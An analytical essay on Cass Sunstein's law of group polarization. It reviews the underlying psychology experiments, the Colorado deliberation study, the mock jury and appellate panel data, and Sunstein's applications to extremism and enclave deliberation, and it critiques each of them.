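# Cass Sunstein's law of group polarization, enclave deliberation and Going to Extremes

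## What the law says and how Sunstein explains it

According to the law of group polarization, people who already lean one way on an issue tend to lean further that way after discussing it together. Social psychologists had been studying this pattern since the early 1960s. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar then at the University of Chicago, brought it into law and political theory. He called it a law in a working paper, *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), and in a journal article with the same title (2002). He also wrote a long essay on it for the Yale Law Journal, *Deliberative Trouble?* (2000), and later based a book on the idea, *Going to Extremes* (2009).

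Sunstein was challenging a long-held view that discussion improves people's judgment. Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist* that differences of opinion in a legislature promote careful deliberation and check the excesses of the majority. The philosopher John Rawls thought discussion combines information and widens the range of arguments, since no one person knows everything the others know. Theorists of deliberative democracy, an ideal of government that answers to the people and also reasons in public, had built on the same idea. Sunstein complained that they had paid little attention to what happens when groups actually talk. If discussion carries a group further in whatever direction it was already heading, then a change of mind after discussion does not show whether anyone has come closer to the truth. A group that leans towards a correct answer will also move further towards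 it, and Sunstein did not claim that the movement is bad in itself.

### From the risky shift to a general pattern

The research began with a study of risk, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961), by James Stoner, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His findings contradicted what most people then assumed, that a committee would compromise and so take fewer chances than its members would alone. As Sunstein describes the experiment, male graduate students of industrial management read twelve problems, each offering a safe course and a risky one. In one, a person with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future. The students had to name the lowest probability of the company being financially sound that would make the move worthwhile. Each student first answered alone. The group then had to agree on a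 unanimous answer, and afterwards each student answered again privately, knowing that this answer could differ from the group's.

In twelve of the thirteen groups, the joint decisions shifted towards greater risk. Private opinions shifted less uniformly: 39% became riskier, 16% became more cautious and 45% did not change. The "risky shift", as psychologists came to call it, was thus an average tendency from the beginning.

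Other researchers soon repeated the finding, and for some years groups seemed simply to like risk. But groups became more cautious when they discussed whether a person should marry, or should board a plane despite severe abdominal pain. Taiwanese groups also shifted towards caution on many of the questions on which American groups had shifted towards risk. Sunstein follows the psychologists who reconciled these results by looking at where each group had started. The best predictor of a shift's direction was the predeliberation median, the middle view in the group before it talked. On this reading, Americans and Taiwanese responded to discussion in the same way and differed only in their starting points. The starting point was also related to the size of the shift. In Stoner's data, the largest shifts came on problems where members had begun well towards the risky end, while problems where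 they had begun near the middle produced little or no shift.

This description covered more than risk. Psychologists found the same movement in French citizens' distrust of American foreign aid, in racial attitudes, in ratings of how attractive people looked in photographs, and in guesses about how far the ancient town of Sodom lies below sea level. By 2009 Sunstein was citing hundreds of studies from more than a dozen countries.

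### The exact claim

In 2000 Sunstein wrote that people who deliberate together "predictably" move to "a more extreme point" on the side they leaned toward before they talked. *Going to Extremes* (2009) uses "usually" instead of "predictably", which fits the evidence better.

Sunstein conceded that the name is somewhat misleading. In group polarization, the members of a group converge on a position more extreme than the middle of their earlier views, rather than splitting into two camps. Two groups that start close together on opposite sides of a question may well end up far apart if each talks only among its own members, but they do so through two separate shifts.

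Psychologists also distinguish group polarization, a shift in members' private views, from choice shift, a shift in the group's joint decision. The two usually occur together, as they did in Stoner's experiment, but one can occur without the other. Under a unanimity rule, for instance, the most stubborn members may pull the decision towards their end of the scale while others agree only to finish the meeting. Sunstein drew the distinction but warned that he would not always keep to it. This affects how his evidence can be interpreted, because a verdict or vote doesn't establish what the group's members came to believe.

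Sunstein illustrates the law with six people who rate their views on nuclear power from −5 (strongly opposed) to +5 (strongly in favour). One is at +1, four are at +2 and one is at +3, so the median is +2. He predicts that the group will decide on +3, and that +3 will also be the median of the views its members give anonymously afterwards. He makes the same prediction for a more divided group with the same median, in which two people start at 0, two at +2 and two at +4. The two who start at +4 would become less extreme if they moved to +3, which the law allows because it predicts how the group's median will move, not how each member will.

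Sunstein knew of only one study that had tested whether the divided group would end in the same place as the united one. In that study, a mock jury experiment he ran with David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman, the shift depended on the median, and the spread of views made no difference. He was less settled about the statistic than his example implies, and wrote in a footnote that what really matters is the mean. The example cannot show which is the better guide, because the median and the mean are both +2 in each of his imaginary groups. The theory also doesn't specify exactly how far a group will shift. The law predicts the direction and, roughly, that groups with more extreme starting views will move further.

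"Extreme" here refers only to a position on the scale that experimenters give the group, not to how the view compares with what the wider population thinks or what would be reasonable. A group could move to the end of the scale and hold a view that most of the country shares. Sunstein pointed out in 1999 that the choice of scale can also affect the result. People who favour better employment opportunities for women but are sceptical of "feminism" should become keener on job opportunities if they discuss them. If they discuss feminism instead, they should become more hostile to it, perhaps to the point of doubting policies they would otherwise have embraced. Sunstein thought that political campaigners understand this and choose their questions accordingly.

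Group polarization also differs from conformity, a better-known effect. Solomon Asch had shown in experiments that people will conform to a group even against the evidence of their eyes. His subjects had to say which of three lines matched another in length, a task on which they normally erred less than 1% of the time. When everyone else in the room, all of them working for Asch, gave the same wrong answer, subjects erred 36.8% of the time. But a group whose members simply conformed to one another would settle at the average of their initial views. Sunstein rejected conformity as the explanation for polarization because polarizing groups move past that average.

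A social cascade is a chain in which each person takes a cue from those who came before. For example, one person fears that a toxic waste dump is dangerous, a second who knows little adopts the fear, and a third and then a fourth find it hard to doubt what the others seem to believe. Some go along because they treat the others' opinions as information, and some because they want to protect their reputations. Nobody in a cascade has to give a reason, whereas group polarization by definition involves discussion. Polarization can also happen all at once, with each member separately deciding to shift position. Sunstein acknowledged that a cascade sometimes leads a group to its more extreme position, but said existing research did not show how often.

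### Why groups move

One explanation starts from the argument pool, meaning all the arguments that a group's members can bring to the discussion. Suppose six people each know two arguments for a new gun law and one against it, and no two people know the same ones. Each starts with one more argument for the law than against it. After all six have spoken, everyone has heard twelve arguments for and six against, a difference of six. The proportions are the same and nobody has pressured anybody, but each person now has much stronger grounds for their original view. If all six had known the same three arguments from the start, discussion would have added nothing, and on this theory their views should not have shifted. Sunstein also notes that people with extreme positions tend to hold them more confidently, which makes their arguments more persuasive than the content alone would.

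Social comparison works through self-image. Many people like to think of themselves as somewhat bolder than average, or somewhat more committed to a cause, but they cannot know what that requires until they learn where the others stand. A person who felt daring but finds that half the room is more daring has to take a riskier position to keep the same self-image. In a 1967 experiment by Allan Teger and Dean Pruitt, people who learned one another's positions without discussion still shifted towards risk, by about half as much as people who talked.

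That result looks like good evidence for comparison, since no one exchanged arguments, but Sunstein saw that it could be read another way. If five sensible people favour a gamble, that is some reason to think it a good one, and a person might shift for that reason without caring about appearances. Psychologists argued over the point for years. In 1977 Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron proposed that comparison motivates the shift and arguments only make it easier. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* replied that arguments alone are enough to explain it. Sunstein thought both processes were real.

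In a shorter essay, *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy* (2002), he gave equal weight to a third process, confidence. People who are unsure of themselves tend to stay near the middle, where a mistake has smaller consequences. When they find that others agree with them, they become more confident and their views become more extreme. Robert Baron and colleagues had found in 1996 that people's views grew more extreme merely because they had learned that others shared them. Sunstein also cites work by Chip Heath and Rich Gonzalez, who found that talking to others made people more confident in their decisions without making the decisions better.

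Shared identity strengthens polarization. In an experiment by Russell Spears and colleagues in 1990, students discussed subjects such as nuclear power and theatre subsidies by computer, some in separate rooms and others face to face. The experimenters told some students that they were taking part as members of a group of first-year psychology students, and treated the rest as individuals. Polarization was greatest among students in separate rooms who were treated as group members, and least among those in separate rooms who were treated as individuals. Among students sitting face to face, the reminder of group membership made no significant difference.

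The psychologist John Turner and colleagues built a complete theory on findings like these. They proposed that people conform to their picture of a typical group member, and that in a group that leans one way, this picture is more extreme than the actual average. Sunstein's objection to conformity as an explanation does not apply to this version of it. He thought the theory overlapped with the other explanations and fitted best where people can easily tell an in-group from an out-group.

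Why groups polarize remains an open question. In *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks*, Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues (2017) offered a new explanation that separates the quantity a group has to decide from the rhetorical frame its members use to argue about it. That frame may be a different quantity, such as a likelihood.

### Mistaking one source for many

Sunstein and the economist Edward Glaeser later turned the informational side of the story into a statistical model. In *Extremism and Social Learning* (2007), they imagine a group trying to estimate some quantity, such as the proper damages in a trial. Before any evidence comes in, the best guess is zero. Each member then receives a private signal, equal to the true value plus a random error. Let P0 be the precision of the starting guess (one divided by its variance) and P1 the precision of a signal. Bayes' rule,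 the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, tells a member who has only one signal to estimate

signal × P1 / (P0 + P1).

If n members exchange independent signals, they should all estimate

(sum of signals) × P1 / (P0 + n × P1).

If P0 = 4 and P1 = 1, three people with signals of 0, 1 and 2 will estimate 0, 0.2 and 0.4 on their own. After they share their signals honestly, all three should settle on 3/7, about 0.43, which is more extreme than any of their initial estimates. Perfectly rational people can therefore polarize, because each was cautious for lack of evidence and the exchange gives them more of it.

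Discussion can mislead a group when its members' evidence overlaps. Suppose instead that all three have read the same newspaper report, which amounts to a signal of 1. Each estimates 0.2. Talking adds no new evidence, so they should stay at 0.2. If they treat the three opinions as three independent findings, they will move to 0.43, as if they had learned something new. Glaeser and Sunstein call people who reason this way "Credulous Bayesians". Their formulas give the following results for this case, where the variance of the error measures how far wrong an estimate is likely to be.

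| Readers of the one report | Estimate | Error variance they believe in | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Three who allow for the shared source | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Three who count it three times | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Ten who count it ten times | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.53 |

A person who ignored the report and guessed zero would have an error variance of 0.25. The three credulous readers do slightly worse, and the ten do more than twice as badly, though they are the most confident. Glaeser and Sunstein prove more generally that credulity makes a group's beliefs more extreme, less accurate and more overconfident, and that if people are credulous enough and share enough of their error, larger groups do worse than smaller ones.

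Their evidence that people are credulous is more circumstantial. They point to Asch's subjects, to the billions that firms spend on advertising, and to an experiment in Colorado in which citizens hardened their views on affirmative action after discussions in which they heard little that was new. Social comparison could also have moved the Colorado groups, and the model provides no way to distinguish its effect from that of credulity.

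### When groups do not polarize

A group split evenly into opposed camps usually moves towards the middle, which psychologists call depolarization. Such groups are useful for theory because the main explanations predict different results for them. Discussion should push the camps further apart if social comparison is the stronger force, but bring them together if arguments are, since each camp would hear points it had not considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments on such groups, with 455 undergraduates. Depolarization was massive, and the usual polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. This supports the argument-pool explanation, at least in groups whose members are willing to listen.

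Sunstein reports that evenly split groups converged most on obscure matters of fact, less on matters of taste such as basketball versus football, and least on prominent public questions such as capital punishment. People who have lived with an issue for years have already heard the arguments on both sides, so another discussion changes their views little. The argument pool explains this pattern, but it doesn't easily explain why the Colorado groups moved on affirmative action, one of the most familiar issues in American politics. Something besides new arguments must have moved them.

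When one or more members know the right answer to a factual question, the group is likely to shift towards it, even if most members started with a different answer. Sunstein also says a group may not polarize if the people defending the majority view argue badly, if a dissenter argues unusually well, or if the push comes from members whom the others find unfriendly. Political parties sometimes moderate because they need to win elections. However, Sunstein still expects a group with dissenters to polarize if it leans one way on balance.

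The word "law" suits a tendency of unmoderated groups that share a lean and have not yet thought the matter through, but it is too strong for discussion in general. Sunstein himself wrote in 1999 that these were "statistical regularities, no more", so the word is acceptable if nobody takes it to mean that a particular group must polarize. Some of the exceptions do not weaken the law, because an observer can check for them beforehand, for example by counting whether a group divides evenly. Others are more worrying. Observers mostly learn that the majority's advocates were "particularly unpersuasive" by seeing that the group did not move, and an exception of that sort can excuse any failure. Turner and colleagues had already remarked that psychologists had no clear answer to which situations should produce polarization. Sunstein's statement in 2009 that there is no nation in which researchers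 have found polarization not to occur sounds stronger than it is, because the studies came from little more than a dozen countries. The setting matters too. *Deliberative Distortions?* finds no routine polarization in 21 deliberative polls, which are moderated discussions among diverse citizens with balanced briefing materials.

### Groups that keep meeting

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who met once. Sunstein worries more about people who meet every week, and he coined the phrase "iterated polarization games" for their repeated discussions. He reasoned that if one discussion makes a group more extreme, a series of discussions should keep moving it until its members hold positions more extreme than any of them held at the start. In 1999 he called this only a thought experiment, and in 2000 he still knew of no study that had tested it. He gave two reasons for taking it seriously.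 After a single discussion, mock juries had often reached awards at least as high as the highest that any juror had favoured beforehand. Some real movements, such as the student radicals of the 1960s, also seemed to have arrived at views that their members could not have accepted early on.

Sunstein admitted that nothing in the research explained why groups ever stop becoming more extreme. He guessed that an outside shock stops them, such as new members with new arguments, a change in the facts, or leaders who find moderation to their advantage. The explanations he relied on differ on how long the shift should last. If groups shift because members hear new arguments, the shift should end after a few meetings, when the arguments run out. Social comparison could continue for longer, because every time the group moves, the position that counts as bolder than average moves with it. Repetition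 may also make people more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often each group member spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it, and found that people who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme. The effect was stronger in groups whose members took up and repeated one another's arguments, as happens in many groups that meet regularly.

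## The Colorado experiment, the mock juries and the federal judges

Much of the early research on group polarization relied on students and hypothetical questions. To show the same pattern in politics and law, Sunstein opened *Going to Extremes* with three studies he had helped run: an experiment with citizens in Colorado, a large set of mock juries and a count of votes by federal judges. Only the Colorado experiment compares people's private views before and after a discussion, so it bears most directly on the law of group polarization.

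### Boulder and Colorado Springs

In 2005 Sunstein, David Schkade and the psychologist Reid Hastie brought together 63 adults in ten groups, usually of six people. Five groups came from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and five from Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. The researchers first reported the results in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2006). The title refers to a proposed national holiday on which citizens would meet to discuss a coming election.

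The researchers screened people for their general politics by asking how liberal or conservative they were, which party they would choose if they knew neither candidate, and how well various public figures would perform as president. In Boulder they sent away people who liked Dick Cheney, the Republican vice president at the time, and in Colorado Springs they sent away people who disliked him. They did not screen for opinions on the three proposals the groups would discuss: that the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, that employers should practise affirmative action by giving some preference to members of traditionally disadvantaged groups, and that states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples.

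Everyone first rated each proposal privately, from 1 (disagree very strongly) to 10 (agree very strongly). Each group then had 15 minutes per issue. A monitor opened numbered envelopes with instructions to discuss the issue and reach a consensus if possible. After all three discussions, everyone rated the proposals privately again.

The Colorado researchers called movement towards a group's own political side "ideological amplification", which meant higher ratings in Boulder and lower ones in Colorado Springs. This shift occurred in 26 of the 30 discussions. The average gap between the two cities' participants grew from 4.59 points to 6.24, while the median spread of opinion within a group fell from 1.17 to 0.69.

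| Average rating | Boulder, before and after | Colorado Springs, before and after | Growth in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming treaty | 9.19 → 9.44 | 5.13 → 2.97 | 2.41 |
| Affirmative action | 5.81 → 6.38 | 2.84 → 1.61 | 1.80 |
| Civil unions | 9.22 → 9.69 | 2.48 → 2.19 | 0.76 |
| All three | 8.07 → 8.50 | 3.48 → 2.26 | 1.65 |

Both cities moved in the expected direction on every issue, but very unevenly. Shifts in Colorado Springs accounted for about three quarters of the increase in the gap between the cities. By issue, global warming accounted for about half of the increase. In Boulder, half of the individual ratings did not change. Sunstein later wrote that Boulder's liberals went from mildly to strongly favourable on affirmative action, which exaggerates a rise from 5.81 to 6.38.

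Part of the imbalance comes from the scale. Boulder's participants began above 9 on the treaty and on civil unions, so their average could rise by only about 0.8 of a point. That ceiling does not explain the result on affirmative action, where their average could have risen by more than four points but rose by little more than half a point. Colorado Springs had less than two points of room on the same issue and moved two thirds of that distance.

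### Amplification and the law's own prediction

The largest shift in the experiment, on global warming in Colorado Springs, is the hardest to count as evidence for the law. Sunstein expected groups that start further from the middle to move further, but these participants started very close to it. Their average was 5.13 on a scale from 1 to 10, where the midpoint is 5.5, so on average they leaned only slightly against a treaty.

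The researchers judged each group's shift by the group's general ideology, not by its starting median on the issue. Suppose a Colorado Springs group had started with a median of 6, mildly in favour of a treaty, and ended at 3. The researchers would have counted this as amplification, because a conservative group had become more conservative, but the strict form of the law predicts that the group would move up from 6. All six city averages started on the expected side of the midpoint, but the law is about individual groups, and an average across five groups does not show where each one started.

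Some conservatives may simply have learned during the discussion what their political side thought about the treaty. The Colorado researchers cited polling from 2005 in which about 70% of Americans favoured the Kyoto Protocol, an international agreement to limit greenhouse gases. Support dropped to 43% when pollsters told people that President Bush rejected it. If something similar happened in Colorado Springs, discussion among like-minded people still changed their views, as John Turner's theory of group identity would predict. But adopting a party's position is different from moving further in a direction people already favoured.

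### Objections to the design

The experiment had no control group of people who gave ratings twice without a discussion in between, so some participants might have changed their ratings simply because they thought about the issues for longer. Jessica Keating, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd later tested this possibility with like-minded groups of students at the University of Colorado Boulder. CU Boulder's *Like-minded discourse breeds extremism* (2016) describes two experiments. In the first, about 80 students discussed whether Barack Obama or George W. Bush was the better president. The second had about 350 participants, dealt with the 2012 contest between Obama and Mitt Romney, and included a condition with no discussion. Students who talked for 15 minutes polarized more than students who only considered their own attitudes.

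This is good evidence that discussion itself has an effect, although in the second experiment the researchers had appointed an extreme member to lead the discussions, who may have caused some of the movement. In both experiments conservatives tended to shift more, as they had in Colorado Springs. Keating pointed out that Romney's supporters had started with more moderate views, which gave them more room to move, but did not claim to know the reason. When asked to recall their earlier attitudes, the students also underestimated how far they had moved, and in the first experiment they did not notice any change.

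*Deliberative Distortions?* raises the further objection that when an experiment asks people to agree, it is hardly surprising or informative that their views converge. This weakens the Colorado finding about reduced diversity, but it does less damage to the finding about extremism, because a group told to agree could have settled on its average. Still, pressure to agree may leave less room for weighing arguments on their merits and so make it easier for social pressure to move a group towards an extreme. Announcing a position aloud may have a similar effect, and the Colorado groups tried to reach a public verdict before their members gave their final private ratings.

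The researchers' best reply is that those final ratings were anonymous, so participants had no need to pretend to agree with their group. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), the published version of the working paper, emphasises that even these anonymous statements became more extreme and less diverse. But anonymity does not remove the influence of an agreement reached a few minutes earlier, and ratings from the same session cannot show whether the new opinions lasted.

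The researchers screened participants because they wanted to study like-minded groups. They argued that such groups are common, since Americans with similar politics often live near one another. In the 2007 version, they called the results "highly likely to be replicated in actual deliberative processes" unless organisers introduce safeguards. That prediction goes further than the experiment allows, because a public meeting in Boulder would include some of the people whom the researchers had sent away, and even one or two of them could bring in arguments that the experimental groups never heard. Sunstein watched videos of several discussions and thought that most participants were trying to listen and be reasonable.

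The effective sample was also smaller than 63 people or 30 discussions. The researchers' main statistical tests treated participants as independent of one another, which they no longer were after talking together for 45 minutes. The 30 discussions came from ten groups that each held three, so the experiment had only ten cases of how discussion affects a group, five on each political side. The direction of the results is consistent enough to survive this objection, but the estimates of their size are much less secure.

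*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) describes the findings again in a journal of political theory. It covers the same participants and the same three issues and adds no new data, so the three papers on Colorado describe one experiment.

### Juries and punitive damages

Punitive damages are payments that punish a wrongdoer, on top of compensation for the victim. American juries sometimes award very different sums in similar cases, and Sunstein, Schkade and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wanted to know why. They first asked about 1,000 people to judge corporate misconduct without discussing it. According to Sunstein, people of different incomes, ages and races largely agreed on how outrageous a company's behaviour was, and on how severely to punish it on a scale from 0 to 6. They disagreed when they had to name a sum of money, because a severe punishment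 could mean $100,000 to one person and $10 million to another.

In *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000), Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman then examined how discussion affects such judgments. About 3,000 people eligible for jury service read about a personal injury case, including arguments on both sides, and recorded their own judgments. They then met in more than 500 juries of six to reach a unanimous verdict. The researchers expected each jury to compromise at about the level of its median member.

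When the mock juries rated punishment from 0 to 8, those with a starting median of 4 or more usually reached a verdict above that median, as in the case of a man who nearly drowned because of a defective yacht. Juries with a starting median below 4 typically became more lenient, as in the case of a shopper who fell when an escalator suddenly stopped. The juries are in some respects better evidence for the law than the Colorado groups, because the researchers had not selected the jurors for their politics, every juror had read both sides' arguments, and each shift was measured from the jury's own starting point.

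However, the researchers compared jurors' private judgments before discussion with the jury's joint verdict afterward, so they measured a choice shift, not a change in jurors' private views.

When juries had to award dollars, the pattern changed, and almost all awards rose, including small ones. Schkade and colleagues called this the severity shift. In 27% of cases, the jury's award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand.

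It is unclear whether the severity shift supports the law, because the dollar scale has no midpoint dividing leniency from punishment. If a small award expresses a lean towards leniency, the law predicts that discussion will shrink it, but the result contradicts this. If any award above zero expresses a lean towards punishment, the law predicts an increase every time. The researchers instead proposed a "rhetorical asymmetry", in which arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. If they are right, the arguments pushed awards up whatever the jury's initial lean, which is a different process from the one Sunstein's law describes.

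Some increase above the median could come from ordinary compromise. Suppose two jurors favour $100,000, two favour $200,000, one favours $500,000 and one favours $5 million. The median is $200,000, but the average is just over $1 million, because a dollar scale has no upper limit and one very high figure can pull the average far above the middle. A jury that settled on the average would therefore seem to have become much more severe. But averaging cannot explain the awards that exceeded every member's starting figure, or those that matched the highest figure when jurors had disagreed, so discussion must have had some further effect in those cases.

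Discussion also made dollar awards more erratic, although people often hope that a jury will even out its members' quirks. The result was useful to companies that wanted limits on punitive damages, and Exxon had funded part of this line of research. When Exxon challenged a punitive award in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court declined to rely on the research because of that funding. The funding does not show that the findings are wrong, but it makes independent replication more important. The jurors also worked from a written summary, and no real defendant had to pay what they awarded.

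### Judges on three-member panels

US federal courts of appeals usually decide cases in panels of three judges. Some panels have only judges appointed by Republican presidents, some have only Democratic appointees, and others are mixed. Sunstein and his collaborators collected tens of thousands of votes, mostly in politically contested areas of law, and classified each as liberal or conservative. A vote for a Black plaintiff alleging racial discrimination, for example, counted as liberal.

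In the areas where the parties' appointees differed, Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 15 percentage points more often than Republican appointees did. When Sunstein compared Democratic appointees on all-Democratic panels with Republican appointees on all-Republican panels, the gap was 34 points.

| Area of law | Party gap on all panels (points) | Gap between single-party panels (points) |
|---|---|---|
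| Gay rights | 41 | 86 |
| Affirmative action | 28 | 49 |
| Disability discrimination | 18 | 33 |
| Sex discrimination | 17 | 46 |
| Environmental Protection Agency decisions | 15 | 36 |

Because courts assign judges to panels at random, a consistent difference between panels is good evidence that colleagues affect how judges vote. If judges could choose their colleagues, the most committed liberals might seek one another out, and all-Democratic panels would look extreme even if their members had no influence on one another. If court officials sent certain disputes to certain panels, the cases might explain the difference. Random assignment makes both explanations unlikely in a large sample.

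Sunstein concluded that like-minded judges become more extreme together, but he had no record of what each judge thought before meeting the others. The 34-point gap could reflect the judges' original opinions, with mixed panels hiding part of the disagreement. A Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees will usually lose a vote on which they disagree. Writing a dissent takes time and may strain relations with colleagues, so the judge may join the majority without being persuaded.

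Judges who never changed their minds could produce the overall figures if they went along with their colleagues often enough on mixed panels. If each party had appointed half of the judges, a judge would sit with two colleagues from the same party about a quarter of the time. With a gap of 34 points on single-party panels, a gap of about 9 points on mixed panels would then produce the overall gap of 15.

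Reluctance to dissent explains the behaviour of judges in the majority less well. Two Democratic appointees can decide a case without their Republican colleague's vote, so if they vote more liberally when the third judge is also a Democratic appointee, deference to a majority isn't the reason. Group polarization could explain the difference, but so could what legal scholars call whistleblowing, in which a judge from the other party threatens to write a dissent that exposes a legally weak ruling to a higher court. Two judges who would like to stretch the law may hold back because of that threat and feel freer when nobody on the panel is likely to make it, even if their private opinions are the same in both cases.

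To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know the judges' private opinions before and after they discussed a case, and published votes do not reveal them. In gay rights cases, Republican appointees voted for gay rights 16% of the time overall and 14% of the time on all-Republican panels, while the rate for Democratic appointees rose from 57% overall to 100% on all-Democratic panels. Democratic appointees therefore accounted for nearly all of the wider gap between the parties on single-party panels, but the votes cannot show whether those judges had become more liberal together or had been holding back on mixed panels.

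Panel composition made no difference in cases on abortion, capital punishment and national security. Sunstein suggested that judges feel too strongly about these subjects for their colleagues to influence them. This is plausible, but he inferred the strength of their convictions from the same votes he was trying to explain. Judges presumably have strong convictions about gay rights as well, and that area had the largest gap between all-Democratic and all-Republican panels of any he listed. The exceptions also fit the idea that judges often go along with colleagues to avoid the trouble of dissenting, since a judge who cares enough about a case will dissent anyway.

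## Enclaves, extremism and the design of institutions

*Going to Extremes* begins with a list of events that seem to have little in common, including the rise of fascism, the student radicalism of the 1960s, the Rwandan genocide, American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, Islamic terrorism and the financial crisis of 2008. Sunstein thought that like-minded people had helped push one another to extremes in all of them. He added that "very bad things can happen" when a group also includes authorities who give orders or assign people to roles.

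### Terrorism, atrocity and the 2008 crisis

Sunstein had already applied the law to terrorism in *Why They Hate Us* (2002), an essay about the September 11 attacks. He called terrorist leaders "polarization entrepreneurs" because they deliberately create the conditions in which groups become more extreme. They separate recruits from other people, punish dissent and encourage a sense of shared humiliation. Many al-Qaeda trainees watched hundreds of hours of video of Muslims suffering in Bosnia, Chechnya and elsewhere. Separation limits the argument pool, and humiliation gives recruits a common identity, which experiments had linked to larger shifts. *To become an extremist, hang around with people you agree with* (2009), a magazine extract from the book, also quotes the terrorism specialist Marc Sageman, who described how a "bunch of guys" radicalised one another until they were ready to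 join a terrorist organisation together.

This account fits the law, but nobody recorded what the recruits believed before they met. Young men who already favoured violence may have sought one another out. Sunstein also chose cases that he knew had ended in extremism. To estimate how much discussion contributed, a researcher would need to compare these groups with others that had similar grievances and were just as isolated but never became violent. The cases can show how polarization might have worked, and whether leaders behaved as if they understood it, but not how large its effect was.

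Some experiments come closer to these cases than the studies of risk do. In one that Sunstein describes, people considered how to respond to police brutality, an apparently unjustified war and sex discrimination by a city council. After discussion, groups moved, for example, from supporting a peaceful march to supporting a sit-in. In other studies, people did office tasks under rude supervisors, and groups judged the supervisors far more harshly than their members had on average beforehand. Anger seems to grow when people share it, but supporting a hypothetical sit-in is very different from killing someone. Words and actions can even shift in opposite directions. Sunstein notes that burglars become more cautious when they discuss possible crimes but take greater risks when they commit them together.

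To explain ethnic conflict, Sunstein built on the economist Timur Kuran, who had studied Turkey and the former Yugoslavia. Kuran argued that people first come under pressure to dress in a way that shows their ethnicity, then to attend meetings, and later to live apart, and that hatred may be a result of this process rather than its cause. Sunstein added that talking more and more within their own ethnic group should make people identify with it more strongly, in the extreme case to the point of war. This is plausible, but Kuran had explained the conflicts without group polarization, since people may go along with a movement to protect their reputations, whatever they privately think.

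Abu Ghraib is even harder to count as a case of the law. According to CJR's *Polar Distress* (2009), a review of the book, Sunstein drew on the Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners, and on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience to authority. Sunstein thought that many of Milgram's subjects put aside their moral doubts because they assumed the experimenter knew better. If so, they were deferring to an expert, and discussion among like-minded people had not made their views more extreme. The psychologist Philip Zimbardo ran the Stanford experiment and stopped it after six days because of the guards' cruelty and the prisoners' distress. According to The New Republic's *The Lucifer Effect*, a review of his book of that name, Zimbardo thought that situations and roles could also account for the conduct of the soldiers at Abu Ghraib, and a guard can act out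 a cruel role without first changing an opinion.

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, writing in Scientific American, interpret both sets of experiments as examples of leaders creating a shared identity and using it to mobilise people for destructive ends. Their account resembles Sunstein's description of terrorist leaders, but gives more weight to how leaders present a cause and less to the arguments that members exchange.

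Sunstein offers little more than an assertion about the financial crisis. He writes that people who were sceptical about the property bubble had supporting statistics but did not get a fair hearing, or were in a sense silenced. That may be true, but investors can also follow rising prices or pursue bonuses without discussing anything.

Sunstein warned that "general explanations can uncover only parts of the picture" of any particular event, and that a good explanation of fascism would not explain the student rebellions. But he also wrote that Islamic terrorism and the 2008 crisis were each the product "in significant part" of group polarization. His evidence is consistent with that claim but cannot establish it, because it provides no way to measure how much polarization contributed to either.

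### From polarized groups to polarized societies

The economist Tyler Cowen, reviewing Sunstein's book on his blog in 2009, accepted that discussion can polarize people but doubted that polarization was increasing. He pointed out that people spend most of their time not talking about controversial problems, and that their views may cool between discussions. He also thought several forces worked against extremism, including ageing populations, the decline of communism and Nazism, the softening effect of wealth and commerce, and the fact that politicians in many countries need to win over the middle.

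Some of these were impressions of the moment, such as the public's muted reaction to the financial crisis. The point about cooling down is more serious. If a shift fades within a week, a group that meets once a month may never move far, and most of the experiments measured people's views only minutes after they had talked. The effect on a whole society also depends on how much political discussion happens among like-minded people. Cowen's objection weakens any direct inference from the law to a more divided country, but not the law itself, which concerns what happens inside a group.

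### The case for enclaves and the case against

Sunstein did not want to stop like-minded people from meeting. He had noticed that in mixed groups, high-status people speak more and have more influence, partly because low-status people lack confidence or fear retaliation. His example is a class on feminism that he taught in Beijing to some forty highly educated men and women, about twenty years before the book. For two hours only the men spoke, and almost all of them were hostile to feminism. In private conversations afterwards, many of the women expressed strong feminist views.

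In an enclave, such people can develop their arguments and gain the confidence to present them elsewhere. Sunstein credits enclaves with helping to make possible the civil rights movement, environmentalism, religious conservatism and the gay rights movement. He also borrows the idea of "second-order diversity", or diversity between groups instead of within them, from the law professor Heather Gerken. If one economics department is conservative and another liberal, each may be an echo chamber, but the profession can learn from both. Like-minded company also gives people the energy to act. Sunstein thinks that people who listen carefully to the other side may become more tolerant but also more passive.

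The same process helped to produce Nazism, hate groups and violent cults. A government that makes it easier for like-minded people to organise will help good and bad causes alike, and polarization is part of what makes both effective. People's attitudes to enclaves therefore depend on how just they think their society is. James Madison preferred large electoral districts and long terms of office, which Sunstein connects with Madison's fear of popular passions such as "a rage for paper money". Someone who thinks existing arrangements are deeply unjust has more reason to accept the risks of enclaves.

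Sunstein would allow enclaves but not let them become isolated. He argues that their members should at some point hear from people who disagree with them, and that outsiders should hear the members' views. He admits that no formula gives the right balance. Timing matters most for people whom others have silenced, because they may need time away from their opponents, and contact too early could silence them again.

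Terrorist groups present the opposite difficulty, because their leaders work to prevent such contact. In the 2002 essay, Sunstein advised governments to prevent terrorist leaders from creating enclaves at all. He considered claims to freedom of association very weak when people are conspiring to kill. Few would disagree about an actual conspiracy, but he extended the advice to enclaves of "potentially like-minded people", who could include many people who have done nothing wrong.

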